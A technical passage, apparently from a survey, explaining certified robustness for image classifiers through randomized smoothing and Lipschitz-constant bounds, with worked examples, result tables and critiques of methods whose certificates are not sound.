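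At any point, the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original cloud's density depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the move, and it increases with that distance. The worst region therefore contains the points that lie furthest back. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and its boundary is perpendicular to the move. In any other region with the same original share, we could swap some points for others further back, keeping the original share the same but lowering the share after the move. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

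For a half-space, the problem has only one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. After the move it lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) − t ahead of the new centre, so the winning class keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ).

No region can lose more than this. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ). The winner stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ,

which is the same as t < R. With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 can lower the winner's share to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 can lower it to one half.

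The radius is tight, meaning that no larger one can be proved from pA and pB alone, because a base classifier whose regions are half-spaces reaches both limits. A real network's regions have other shapes, so the robust radius of its smoothed classifier is usually larger than R.

The proof also connects smoothing to the Lipschitz constants of the first section. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state the limit as an inequality for any region and any two centres. In their form, Φ⁻¹ of the region's share changes by at most the distance between the centres divided by σ. So if we use

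h_c(x) = Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + noise) = c))

as the score of class c, every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The margin between two scores can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and the margin divided by 2/σ is exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius. As with the linear classifier, the radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but here the noise sets the constant and the network's weights do not affect it. The singular values of the base classifier can help only indirectly, by making its answers steadier under noise, which a later section examines.

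Salman, Li and colleagues derived the constant 1/σ in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Let p be the share of the noise that falls in the region, and let φ be the standard normal density. Moving the centre of the noise in any direction changes p at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, with equality for a half-space. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

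The linear classifier with score 3a + 4b − 5 is a useful check because its region is a half-space. At the point (3, 1), the score is 8. With σ = 0.5, the noisy score is normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so pA = Φ(8/2.5) = Φ(3.2) = 0.9993. The smoothing radius is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, which is exactly the robust radius. Any other σ would give the same radius.

### From votes to a certificate

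For a neural network nobody can compute pA exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most frequent class.
2. Classify a large fresh batch of N noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on pA that fails with a probability of at most α, typically 0.001.
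4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch to avoid a bias. Chance often gives the winning class a few extra votes, so its share of the votes that selected it tends to be too high.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the class received k votes, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. At any lower p, a count that high would be even less likely. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 given by the raw vote share of 0.9. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.56.

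Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that pA is 1. If all N copies get the same class, the bound solves p^N = α. For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this gives p = 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. Larger samples raise this ceiling slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
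| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

In the linear example, the procedure with 100,000 copies would typically certify a radius of about 1.55 at σ = 0.5, close to the true 1.6. At σ = 0.25 it could not certify more than 0.95, even if every copy were classified the same way.

The failure probability applies to each input separately. For any fixed input, even one that an attacker chose, the random noise leads to an invalid radius with a probability of at most 0.001. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an average of up to ten radii could therefore be invalid. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can invalidate the guarantee, as a later section explains.

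The sampling is slow. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, used 100,000 noisy copies of each image on a data-centre graphics processor. They measured 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on the older processor that Cohen and colleagues used. Brau and colleagues point out that even a prediction without a certificate needs sampling and a vote, because the smoothed classifier has no explicit formula.

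Stopping the sampling once the vote is clear saves time without weakening the guarantee, provided the bound allows for it. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the user fixed N in advance, so it isn't valid when the program uses the running count to decide when to stop. Voracek (2024) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with little change in certified accuracy.

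Discarding votes also breaks the guarantee, though less obviously. Some systems drop the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and compute the winner's share among the rest. Khilji and colleagues show that the formula then fails because the theorem controls the share of all noisy copies that land in a fixed region, but the number of copies that survive the filter also changes as the centre moves.

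The smallest counterexample from Khilji and colleagues has one input coordinate and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which get label zero, and above 1, which get label one. At the input −0.1, label zero receives 57.6 percent of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That is too large, because by symmetry the winner changes at 0, a distance of 0.1. As shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, the two labels get 0.184 and 0.136, and with these the two-probability formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes within the computed radius in a released system with a confidence filter. They prove that the usual formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex set, and that in general the discarded copies have to stay in the denominator.

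### Base classifiers that cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is only useful if that classifier usually gives the same answer under noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the brightness range, so a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image looks like static with a faint picture in it. A network trained only on clean images guesses almost at random at this noise level.

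Cohen and colleagues therefore added the same noise to the training images. The table shows the effect. All figures come from Lin and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies, and accuracies are percentages of test images.

| Data set | Base classifier | Certified at l2 radius 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
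| CIFAR-10 | Training with noise | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble, with noise | 60.1 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 123.5 |
| ImageNet | Training with noise | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 123.5 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble, with noise | 56.5 | 50.1 | 39.6 | 120.3 |

The ensemble, due to Horváth and colleagues, combines several networks. Their individual errors under noise partly cancel, which makes the vote more lopsided.

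Salman, Li and colleagues trained the base classifier on adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier. At radius 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 43 to 58 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 49 to 56 percent on ImageNet. These figures use the best σ for each radius, so a row of results across radii usually describes several classifiers.

Another approach removes the noise instead of changing the classifier. In denoised smoothing, which Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, the program passes each noisy copy through a denoising network and then to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f.

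Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps, so it has learned to denoise at every noise level. The program scales the noisy copy, finds the step whose noise level matches σ, and estimates the clean image in a single pass. Running all the steps would produce a sharper image, but the model might invent details that belong to another class. With two large pretrained networks and no further training, Carlini and colleagues certified 71 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

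Later diffusion methods have raised certified accuracy further by doing more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure (Xiao and colleagues, 2022) denoises each copy several times and takes a vote among the results, and it reached about 78 percent on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Chen and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model as the classifier and reported more than 80 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 and more than 70 percent at 0.5. These are among the strongest published results with the full guarantee. Even in the earlier system of Carlini and colleagues, each vote requires running a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and the certificate needs thousands of votes.

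Lin and colleagues' comparison includes one even higher result, 74.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, for a 2025 method by Hong and colleagues that uses noise of unequal strength. Such noise certifies an ellipsoid, whose shortest half-axis is the l2 radius. The published figure is comparable with the others only if it uses that half-axis.

### What more noise costs

At a fixed pA, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the image, so pA falls and the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled about 77 percent of the test images correctly at σ = 0.25, 66 percent at 0.5 and 47 percent at 1.0. The lowest noise level gives the best accuracy but cannot certify a radius above 0.95. The user has to choose σ before certification, and this choice limits the radii that can be certified.

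Smoothing certifies only small l-infinity radii. The conversion in the first section divides the l2 radius by about 55 for CIFAR-10 and by 388 for ImageNet images of the usual size. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the l2 radius is 1.9, which converts to 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10, barely above the standard test radius of 8/255, and 1.25/255 on ImageNet. Most images get smaller radii because their votes are well short of unanimous.

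A different noise distribution cannot solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random smoothing might be unable to certify l∞ robustness for high-dimensional images* (2020) that any noise which guarantees an l-infinity radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation at least of the order of ε√d on almost all of the d coordinates. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ε√d is 1.74, although the whole brightness range is only 1. The proof covers methods that, like the theorem above, use only the vote shares, so a method that also uses the structure of the base classifier could avoid this limit.

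Many papers on smoothing report the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, with zero for images that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Sun, Mao and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that the field should stop using it. One of their reasons is that Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hard one adds only 0.25σ, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds nothing. Training for a high average therefore favours easy images. Sun and colleagues reached a record average by discarding hard training images.

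They also prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. The always-"cat" classifier from the first section, which is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, gets a unanimous vote on every image. With 100,000 copies its average radius is 0.1 × 3.81σ = 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases. At σ = 2 it is 0.76, compared with roughly 0.5 for a noise-trained network at σ = 0.5, but its certified accuracy never exceeds 10 percent.

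### Can a network predict the vote?

Since the votes take nearly all the time, several groups have tried to replace them with a prediction. Two methods from 2026 show how much of the guarantee can be kept when this is done.

Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, still takes votes, but in advance. It classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and records the vote shares, then trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image. For CIFAR-10 the preparation takes about 500 million evaluations of the base classifier, so RRISE saves computation overall only after certifying roughly 50,000 images.

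The surrogate may overestimate pA, so RRISE corrects for this. On held-out images, it compares the surrogate's top probability with a Clopper–Pearson bound from real votes, then picks an offset δ at least as large as the overestimate on a chosen fraction of the images. For a new image with predicted probability q, the radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(q − δ). This is a form of conformal calibration, a statistical technique that uses past errors to bound future ones.

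Park and colleagues prove that if a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, then q − δ is no larger than pA with a probability of at least one minus a failure level that the user picks. This guarantee is weaker than Cohen and colleagues', which holds for every fixed input and leaves only the noise to chance. The RRISE guarantee holds on average over inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who looks for images on which the surrogate overestimates pA.

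The robustness guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. When the radius is positive, the theorem guarantees that the surrogate and the smoothed classifier give the same answer at x, and that the smoothed classifier keeps this answer throughout the ball. The surrogate may change its answer inside the ball, so a user who runs only the surrogate has no guarantee from the theorem that an attacker's perturbed image will get the same answer as the original.

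The main experiments allow a failure level of 0.25, compared with the usual 0.001 for sampling. Stricter levels need a larger offset δ. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, δ rises from 0.02 at level 0.25 to 0.40 at level 0.01. With δ at 0.40, even a completely certain surrogate gets a bound of 0.6 and a radius of 0.06. On CIFAR-100, δ at level 0.01 is 0.76, so no bound can reach one half and no image can have a positive radius.

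Park and colleagues nevertheless list the same certified accuracy for CIFAR-100, 33.91 percent, at all four failure levels, although by their own definition it should be zero at the strictest level. The column appears to contain the surrogate's ordinary accuracy. This casts doubt on their headline result that RRISE comes within 0.84 points of sampling, because that result uses the same measure at radius zero.

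Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, replaces votes with samples from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. To find this distribution, it computes how the network's last hidden layer responds to a tiny change in the input and assumes that the response to the full noise is proportional. Under this assumption the class scores are approximately normal, and a formula called the Laplace bridge converts their mean and variance into a Dirichlet distribution. The program draws 100,000 samples, counts how often the top class wins, and puts the Clopper–Pearson bound for this count into the formula for the radius. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

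Lin and colleagues call the result a "statistically valid lower bound", and it is one for the Dirichlet distribution. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs a lower bound on the probability that the network itself gives the winning class under noise. Lin and colleagues' own theorem limits the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the one that follows from normal scores, but it contains a constant that they do not compute and leaves out the error of the proportional response. The procedure subtracts nothing for either error, so the radii are estimates, with no proof that they lie below the robust radius.

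The assumption of a proportional response is accurate for small perturbations but doubtful at these noise levels. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 28, the same length as changing every colour value by half the brightness range.

For networks trained without noise and smoothed at σ = 0.5, sampling certifies 4.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, while the published figure for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing is 83.4 percent. That radius requires pA to be at least 0.69. With 100,000 votes the sampling error is below half a percentage point, so sampling would have found nearly every image that met the requirement. The radius reported by Laplace-Bridged Smoothing therefore conflicts with the network's votes for more than three quarters of the test images. The figures cannot describe the base classifier without noise either, because the published figure at radius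 1.0 is 75.2 percent, and attacks of half that size usually bring an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network close to zero accuracy.

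## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a margin into a radius?

The smoothing radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant that the noise sets, and estimating the margin takes thousands of votes. If we know a Lipschitz constant for the network itself, we don't need the noise. The scores at the input give the exact margin, and dividing it by the constant gives a radius for the original network that doesn't depend on chance. However, it is difficult to find a constant that is both proven and small.

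### Where the √2 comes from

Let F(x) be the list of class scores at the input x, M the margin, and L a Lipschitz constant of F in l2. A perturbation d then changes the list of scores by a vector of length at most L‖d‖. The label can change only if the winning score falls by some amount p and a rival's score rises by some amount q, with p + q at least M. Both changes are coordinates of the same vector, so

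p² + q² ≤ L²‖d‖².

For a given p² + q², the sum p + q is largest when p and q are equal, and it is then √2 times the square root of p² + q². The margin can therefore shrink by at most √2 L‖d‖, and no perturbation smaller than

R = M / (√2 L)

can change the label.

For example, if L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3 and 1, the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 1.41. The smallest change to the scores that closes the gap moves both to 2 and has length √2. Dividing the margin by L alone would give a radius of 2, which is unsound.

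The factor multiplying L in the radius depends on what L limits. In smoothing, each score could change at a rate of up to 1/σ, so the margin could shrink at twice that rate and the factor was 2. The factor is also 2 if we measure both inputs and scores in the l-infinity norm, which gives a radius of M/(2L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the l2 theorem. It uses the scores before softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, because softmax doesn't change which class is highest. The work builds on *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which derived radii for individual inputs from the slope of the difference between two scores.

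### Using the difference between two weight rows

A perturbation that raises every score by the same amount does not change the label, but the formula above still counts the change in scores against the margin. A tighter formula counts only the change in the difference between two classes' scores.

The last layer computes each score as a row of weights times the last hidden layer, plus a bias. The difference between the scores of the winning class c and a rival j therefore depends on the hidden layer only through the row difference w_c − w_j. If L_sub is a Lipschitz constant for everything before the last layer, this score difference changes by at most L_sub × ‖w_c − w_j‖ per unit of distance. The certified radius is

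R = the smallest value, over all rivals j, of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_sub × ‖w_c − w_j‖).

Suppose the two rows are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their difference, (0, 0.4), has length 0.4, and the matrix they form has spectral norm √2. The simpler formula divides the margin by √2 × √2 = 2, while this one divides it by 0.4, so the radius is five times larger. This formula never gives a smaller radius than the simpler one, because the row difference is the transposed matrix applied to the vector (1, −1). That vector has length √2, so the difference has length at most √2 times the spectral norm.

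The formula takes the minimum over all other classes, because the class with the second-highest logit doesn't always have the closest decision boundary. With L_sub = 1, if a class's logit is 2 below the top logit and its row difference has length 1, its boundary is at least 2 away from the input. If another class's logit is 3 below and its row difference has length 3, its boundary might be only 1 away.

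Hein and Andriushchenko derived this bound for networks with one hidden layer, and Tsuzuku and colleagues used it for deep ones.

### One constant for each layer

The usual way to find L is to bound each layer separately. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Luo and colleagues prove the general rule, which is that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, whatever its bias, since the bias shifts every output equally. ReLU's constant is 1. For an ordinary network with K linear layers this gives

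L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this bound to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

The two-neuron network from the section on interval bounds has a first layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and spectral norm √2. Its output weights (1, −0.5) have length 1.12, so the product of the two norms is 1.58. The network has a single score and its label changes when that score reaches zero, so the radius is the score divided by this product, with no extra factor of √2. At the input (1, 0) the score is 0.5 and the certified l2 radius is 0.5/1.58 = 0.316. This equals the robust radius, because the nearest boundary point is (0.9, −0.3). The two agree because the first layer stretches every direction by the same factor, and the next section explains why that property matters.

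Programs usually compute a spectral norm by the power method. They start with a random vector, then repeatedly multiply it by the matrix and its transpose and rescale it. This turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. Stopping too early can make the radius too large, as a later section explains. Scaman and Virmaux, and also Tsuzuku and colleagues, showed how to apply the method to convolutions, the layers that most image classifiers use, without writing out their enormous matrices.

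When a network adds the outputs of two functions, their Lipschitz constants add too. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, so if the branch has constant 1, the block gets the bound 1 + 1 = 2. The standard attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

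The product depends only on the weights, so the user computes it once, after training. Certifying each new input then takes one forward pass to get the scores, a subtraction and a division. It requires no sampling, and no search over ε as with interval bounds.

### Why an ordinary network gets a useless radius

Nearly every standard network without attention has a finite product bound on L, so in principle the theorem gives it a certified radius. In practice the radius is usually close to zero, either because the bound is loose or because the network's output changes steeply near its inputs.

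Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each cause contributes. For a small, ordinarily trained network on images of 28 by 28 pixels, the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in each of about nine pixels. DeepFool, an attack that looks for small adversarial perturbations, found them at a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times as far. The table splits this gap into three factors and compares the network with one they trained to have large certified radii.

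| | Ordinary training | Trained for large radii |
|---|---|---|
| Median certified radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |
| Factor lost by using the product bound instead of the global Lipschitz constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Factor lost by using the global constant instead of the local one near each input | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Remaining factor between the radius and DeepFool's perturbation | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, nearly all of the loss comes from multiplying the layers' constants. The global and local constants are estimated from the largest gradients found, so the true loss from the product may be somewhat less than 39.9. As with interval bounds, training can produce networks on which a loose method becomes fairly tight.

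The product bound tends to get looser with depth. ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer residual network, has 27 residual blocks. Even if every branch had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the skip connection would bring each block's bound to 2. The product over the blocks would then be 2²⁷, about 134 million, and a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.00000005.

But a better bound cannot certify a large radius if the network's margin falls steeply near the input. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, along the direction in which it falls fastest at the image. The margin was 10.2 at the image and reached zero within a distance of about 0.07, so it fell by about 146 per unit of distance on average. Since the margin can fall by at most √2 L per unit of distance, L must be at least about 103. The robust radius is at most about 0.07, so no sound method can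 certify a larger one, however much computation it uses.

By comparison, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Such a network is built so that its scores never change by more than its input does, measured in l2 norm. With L = 1, that radius corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2 = 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's. This comparison covers a single image, so it is weak evidence of how the two kinds of network differ on average.

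### Better constants after training

When the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants makes the bound loose, a more careful calculation can tighten it, but computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Scaman and Virmaux proved this by showing that a fast algorithm for this could also minimise a concave quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be hard.

The product bound is loose because it multiplies the layers' maximum stretches, as if the same perturbation received all of them. For example, a network's first layer might multiply a by 3 and b by 1/3, and its second layer, after the ReLUs, might multiply the first neuron by 1/3 and the second by 3. The outputs are ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), so the Lipschitz constant is 1, but both spectral norms are 3 and the product bound is 9. Five such blocks in a row would still have a constant of 1, but a product bound of 59,049.

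Scaman and Virmaux showed that the product of the layers' spectral norms is exact only if each ReLU layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. If these directions are random and each matrix has one dominant singular value, every ReLU layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π, or about 100 in total for a network with five linear layers and four ReLU layers. They consider this the most that a tighter bound can hope to gain, since the directions in trained networks are not independent.

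Their method, SeqLip, recovers part of this loss. It splits the network into pairs of neighbouring matrices and looks for the pattern of active neurons that gives the largest stretch across each pair. With up to 20 neurons per layer, it can try every pattern. For wider layers they used a greedy search, which came within 1 percent of the correct maximum wherever they could check. But the greedy search may miss the worst pattern and return a constant that is too small, so a radius based on it isn't certified.

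LipSDP avoids this problem. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1. For any two inputs, let Δx be the difference between them, and let Δy and Δz be the resulting differences at a neuron before and after its ReLU. Then

Δz × (Δy − Δz) ≥ 0.

To prove that √ρ is a Lipschitz constant, LipSDP looks for multipliers λ ≥ 0, one for each neuron, such that

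ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖output difference‖² ≥ 2 × the sum of λ × Δz × (Δy − Δz)

for all values of Δx and Δz, including values that no ReLU could produce. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the output difference is at most √ρ‖Δx‖.

In the example with the weights 3 and 1/3, the multipliers 1/9 and 9 prove that ρ = 1 works. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

(Δx₁ − Δz₁/3)² + (Δx₂ − 3Δz₂)²,

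which cannot be negative. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, 1, where the product gives 9.

In general, the condition is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. Its size makes it difficult, because the matrix has a row for every neuron in the network. Using one multiplier per layer instead of one per neuron makes the problem easier but the bound looser.

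Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more precise version, with an additional condition for each pair of neurons, and reported that its bounds almost matched the true constant. But the pair condition can fail for ReLU. It requires the difference between two neurons' outputs to change by no more than the difference between their inputs. If one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −1 to 0, the difference between the inputs stays at 1, but the difference between the outputs grows from 0 to 1. The bounds from this version are therefore not guaranteed to hold, though those from the version with one multiplier per neuron are.

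Several later methods solve the same problem faster. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which they can do because most of the matrix is zero. This gives the same bound and saves more time on deeper networks. Other methods rewrite the problem so that gradient-based methods can solve it. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP and its successors still scale much worse than the product of norms. However, the bound has to be computed only once per network, and each input then needs only a forward pass.

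### Bounds that hold only near the input

A global constant covers the steepest place anywhere in the input space, which may be far from the image in question. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore bound the slope only within a distance r of the input. Let S(r) be the largest slope, within that distance, of the difference between the winning score and a rival's. The label cannot change within a distance of

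the smaller of r and (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / S(r).

The certified radius cannot exceed r, because the bound on the slope holds only within distance r of the input. A larger r raises this cap but can also include steeper regions, so the user searches for the best r and takes the smallest result over all rival classes.

In the two-neuron network, the score at the input (0, 1) is 1, and the global Lipschitz constant of 1.58 certifies a radius of 0.632. Near this input the second neuron is inactive and the score is a + b, whose slope is √2. The second neuron stays inactive at every distance below 0.707 from the input, so the local slope certifies a radius of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, which is the robust radius.

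Hein and Andriushchenko compared radii from the global and local bounds on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. Without regularisation, the global radii were on average 0.69 times the local ones on MNIST and 0.22 times on CIFAR-10. The largest difference was nearly a factor of 8, for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of 8 is far larger than the factor of 1.13 that Tsuzuku and colleagues found between global and local constants. The two studies used different networks and made different comparisons. Hein and Andriushchenko's global bound is a product of norms, so part of their factor probably comes from the looseness of the product and not from steep regions elsewhere.

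The user has to compute local bounds separately for every input, which loses the main advantage of the Lipschitz approach. For one hidden layer, the calculation by Hein and Andriushchenko sums a term for each pair of hidden neurons, about a million pairs in their networks, and repeats this for every rival class and every r in the search. For deeper networks the amount of computation grows rapidly, because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

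They concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks. They argued that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant is large. But a robust classifier doesn't need scores of that shape. Brau and colleagues point out that, with two classes, the score can be the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius equals the robust radius at every input. A small global constant is therefore compatible with the best possible certificates for any boundary between two classes, although training a network to come close to such a score is a separate problem.

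### Estimates of the constant are not proofs

Estimating a Lipschitz constant is much easier than bounding it. The best-known method based on such an estimate is the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It computes the gradient at random points near the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood. It then divides the margin by this estimate, much as in the local bound above.

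The method works on large networks, but as Fazlyab and colleagues note, its estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a steep region fills only a tiny part of the neighbourhood, the samples will probably miss it. The estimated constant is then too small, and the score is larger than the robust radius.

Goodfellow objected in 2018 that the estimated radius can be far too large for networks with uninformative gradients. Suppose a network first rounds every colour value to the nearest of 256 levels. Its output is constant between the rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point and the estimated radius is infinite. An attacker can still change the label by moving a few values across a threshold.

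In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) estimate the constant from the network's depth, width and weight variance instead of its individual weights, which they treat as random numbers. Their formula predicts that wider and shallower networks have smaller constants. But it gives an expected value for random networks, and they leave for future work whether its assumptions still hold after training. The formula may help in choosing a design, but putting its result into M/(√2 L) doesn't give a certified radius for any particular network.

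## Why do the singular values of the weights matter?

The certified radius is M/(√2 L), where M is the margin and L is usually the product of the layers' spectral norms. Making the spectral norms smaller reduces L, but it usually reduces M too, so it may not enlarge the radius.

### Rescaling the weights changes nothing

Suppose we double every weight in the two-neuron network from the section on interval bounds. The spectral norm of the first layer rises from √2 to 2√2 and the length of the output weights from 1.12 to 2.24, so the product bound rises from 1.58 to 6.32. The score at (1, 0) also rises fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, so the certified radius stays at 2/6.32 = 0.316. In a ReLU network with K layers, scaling every weight matrix by a positive number c, and the biases to match, multiplies both the scores and the product bound by c^K.

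*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) makes the same point about the exact Lipschitz constant. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its decision boundary, accuracy or robustness, so a 1-Lipschitz network is not necessarily robust. For example, the ResNet-56 of the previous section had a margin of 10.2 at one image and a Lipschitz constant of at least 103. Dividing its scores by that constant reduces the margin to at most 0.1, and the boundary is still only 0.07 from the image.

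A smaller spectral norm enlarges the certified radius only if the margin shrinks by a smaller factor. Lowering the large singular values relative to the small ones can sometimes achieve this, but dividing a whole matrix by a number cannot, because it shrinks all the singular values by the same factor.

### What unequal singular values cost

The effect is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Let the network multiply the input x by K square, invertible matrices and then take the product with a vector u of output weights:

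s = uᵀ W_K … W₁ x + bias.

The whole network is one linear classifier, so we know its robust radius exactly. The product bound gives a smaller or equal radius:

robust radius = |s| / ‖uᵀ W_K … W₁‖

certified radius = |s| / (‖u‖ × σmax(W_K) × … × σmax(W₁))

Here σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values of a matrix. Multiplying a vector by W changes its length by a factor of at least σmin and at most σmax. Applying the lower limit K times gives

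‖uᵀ W_K … W₁‖ ≥ ‖u‖ × σmin(W_K) × … × σmin(W₁).

Dividing one radius by the other, we get

certified radius ≥ robust radius / (κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κ_K),

where κ is the condition number σmax/σmin of each layer. If every layer is orthogonal, or a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, then every κ is 1 and the certified radius equals the robust radius. With ten layers of condition number 2, the certified radius can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too small.

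A single-layer example shows why the certified radius can be smaller than the robust radius. Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, let u be (0, 1), and let the input be (a, b). The score is 0.5b, so its slope is 0.5, but the product bound on the slope is 2 × 1 = 2. The certified radius is a quarter of the robust radius because the bound includes the factor of 2 that W applies to a, even though a doesn't affect the score.

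The loss of 1,024 is a worst case that occurs only when every layer passes the output direction through its weakest singular value. If u is (1, 0), the score is 2a and the bound of 2 is exact, although the condition number is still 4. Equal singular values are sufficient for an exact bound in a deep linear network, but this example shows that they are not necessary.

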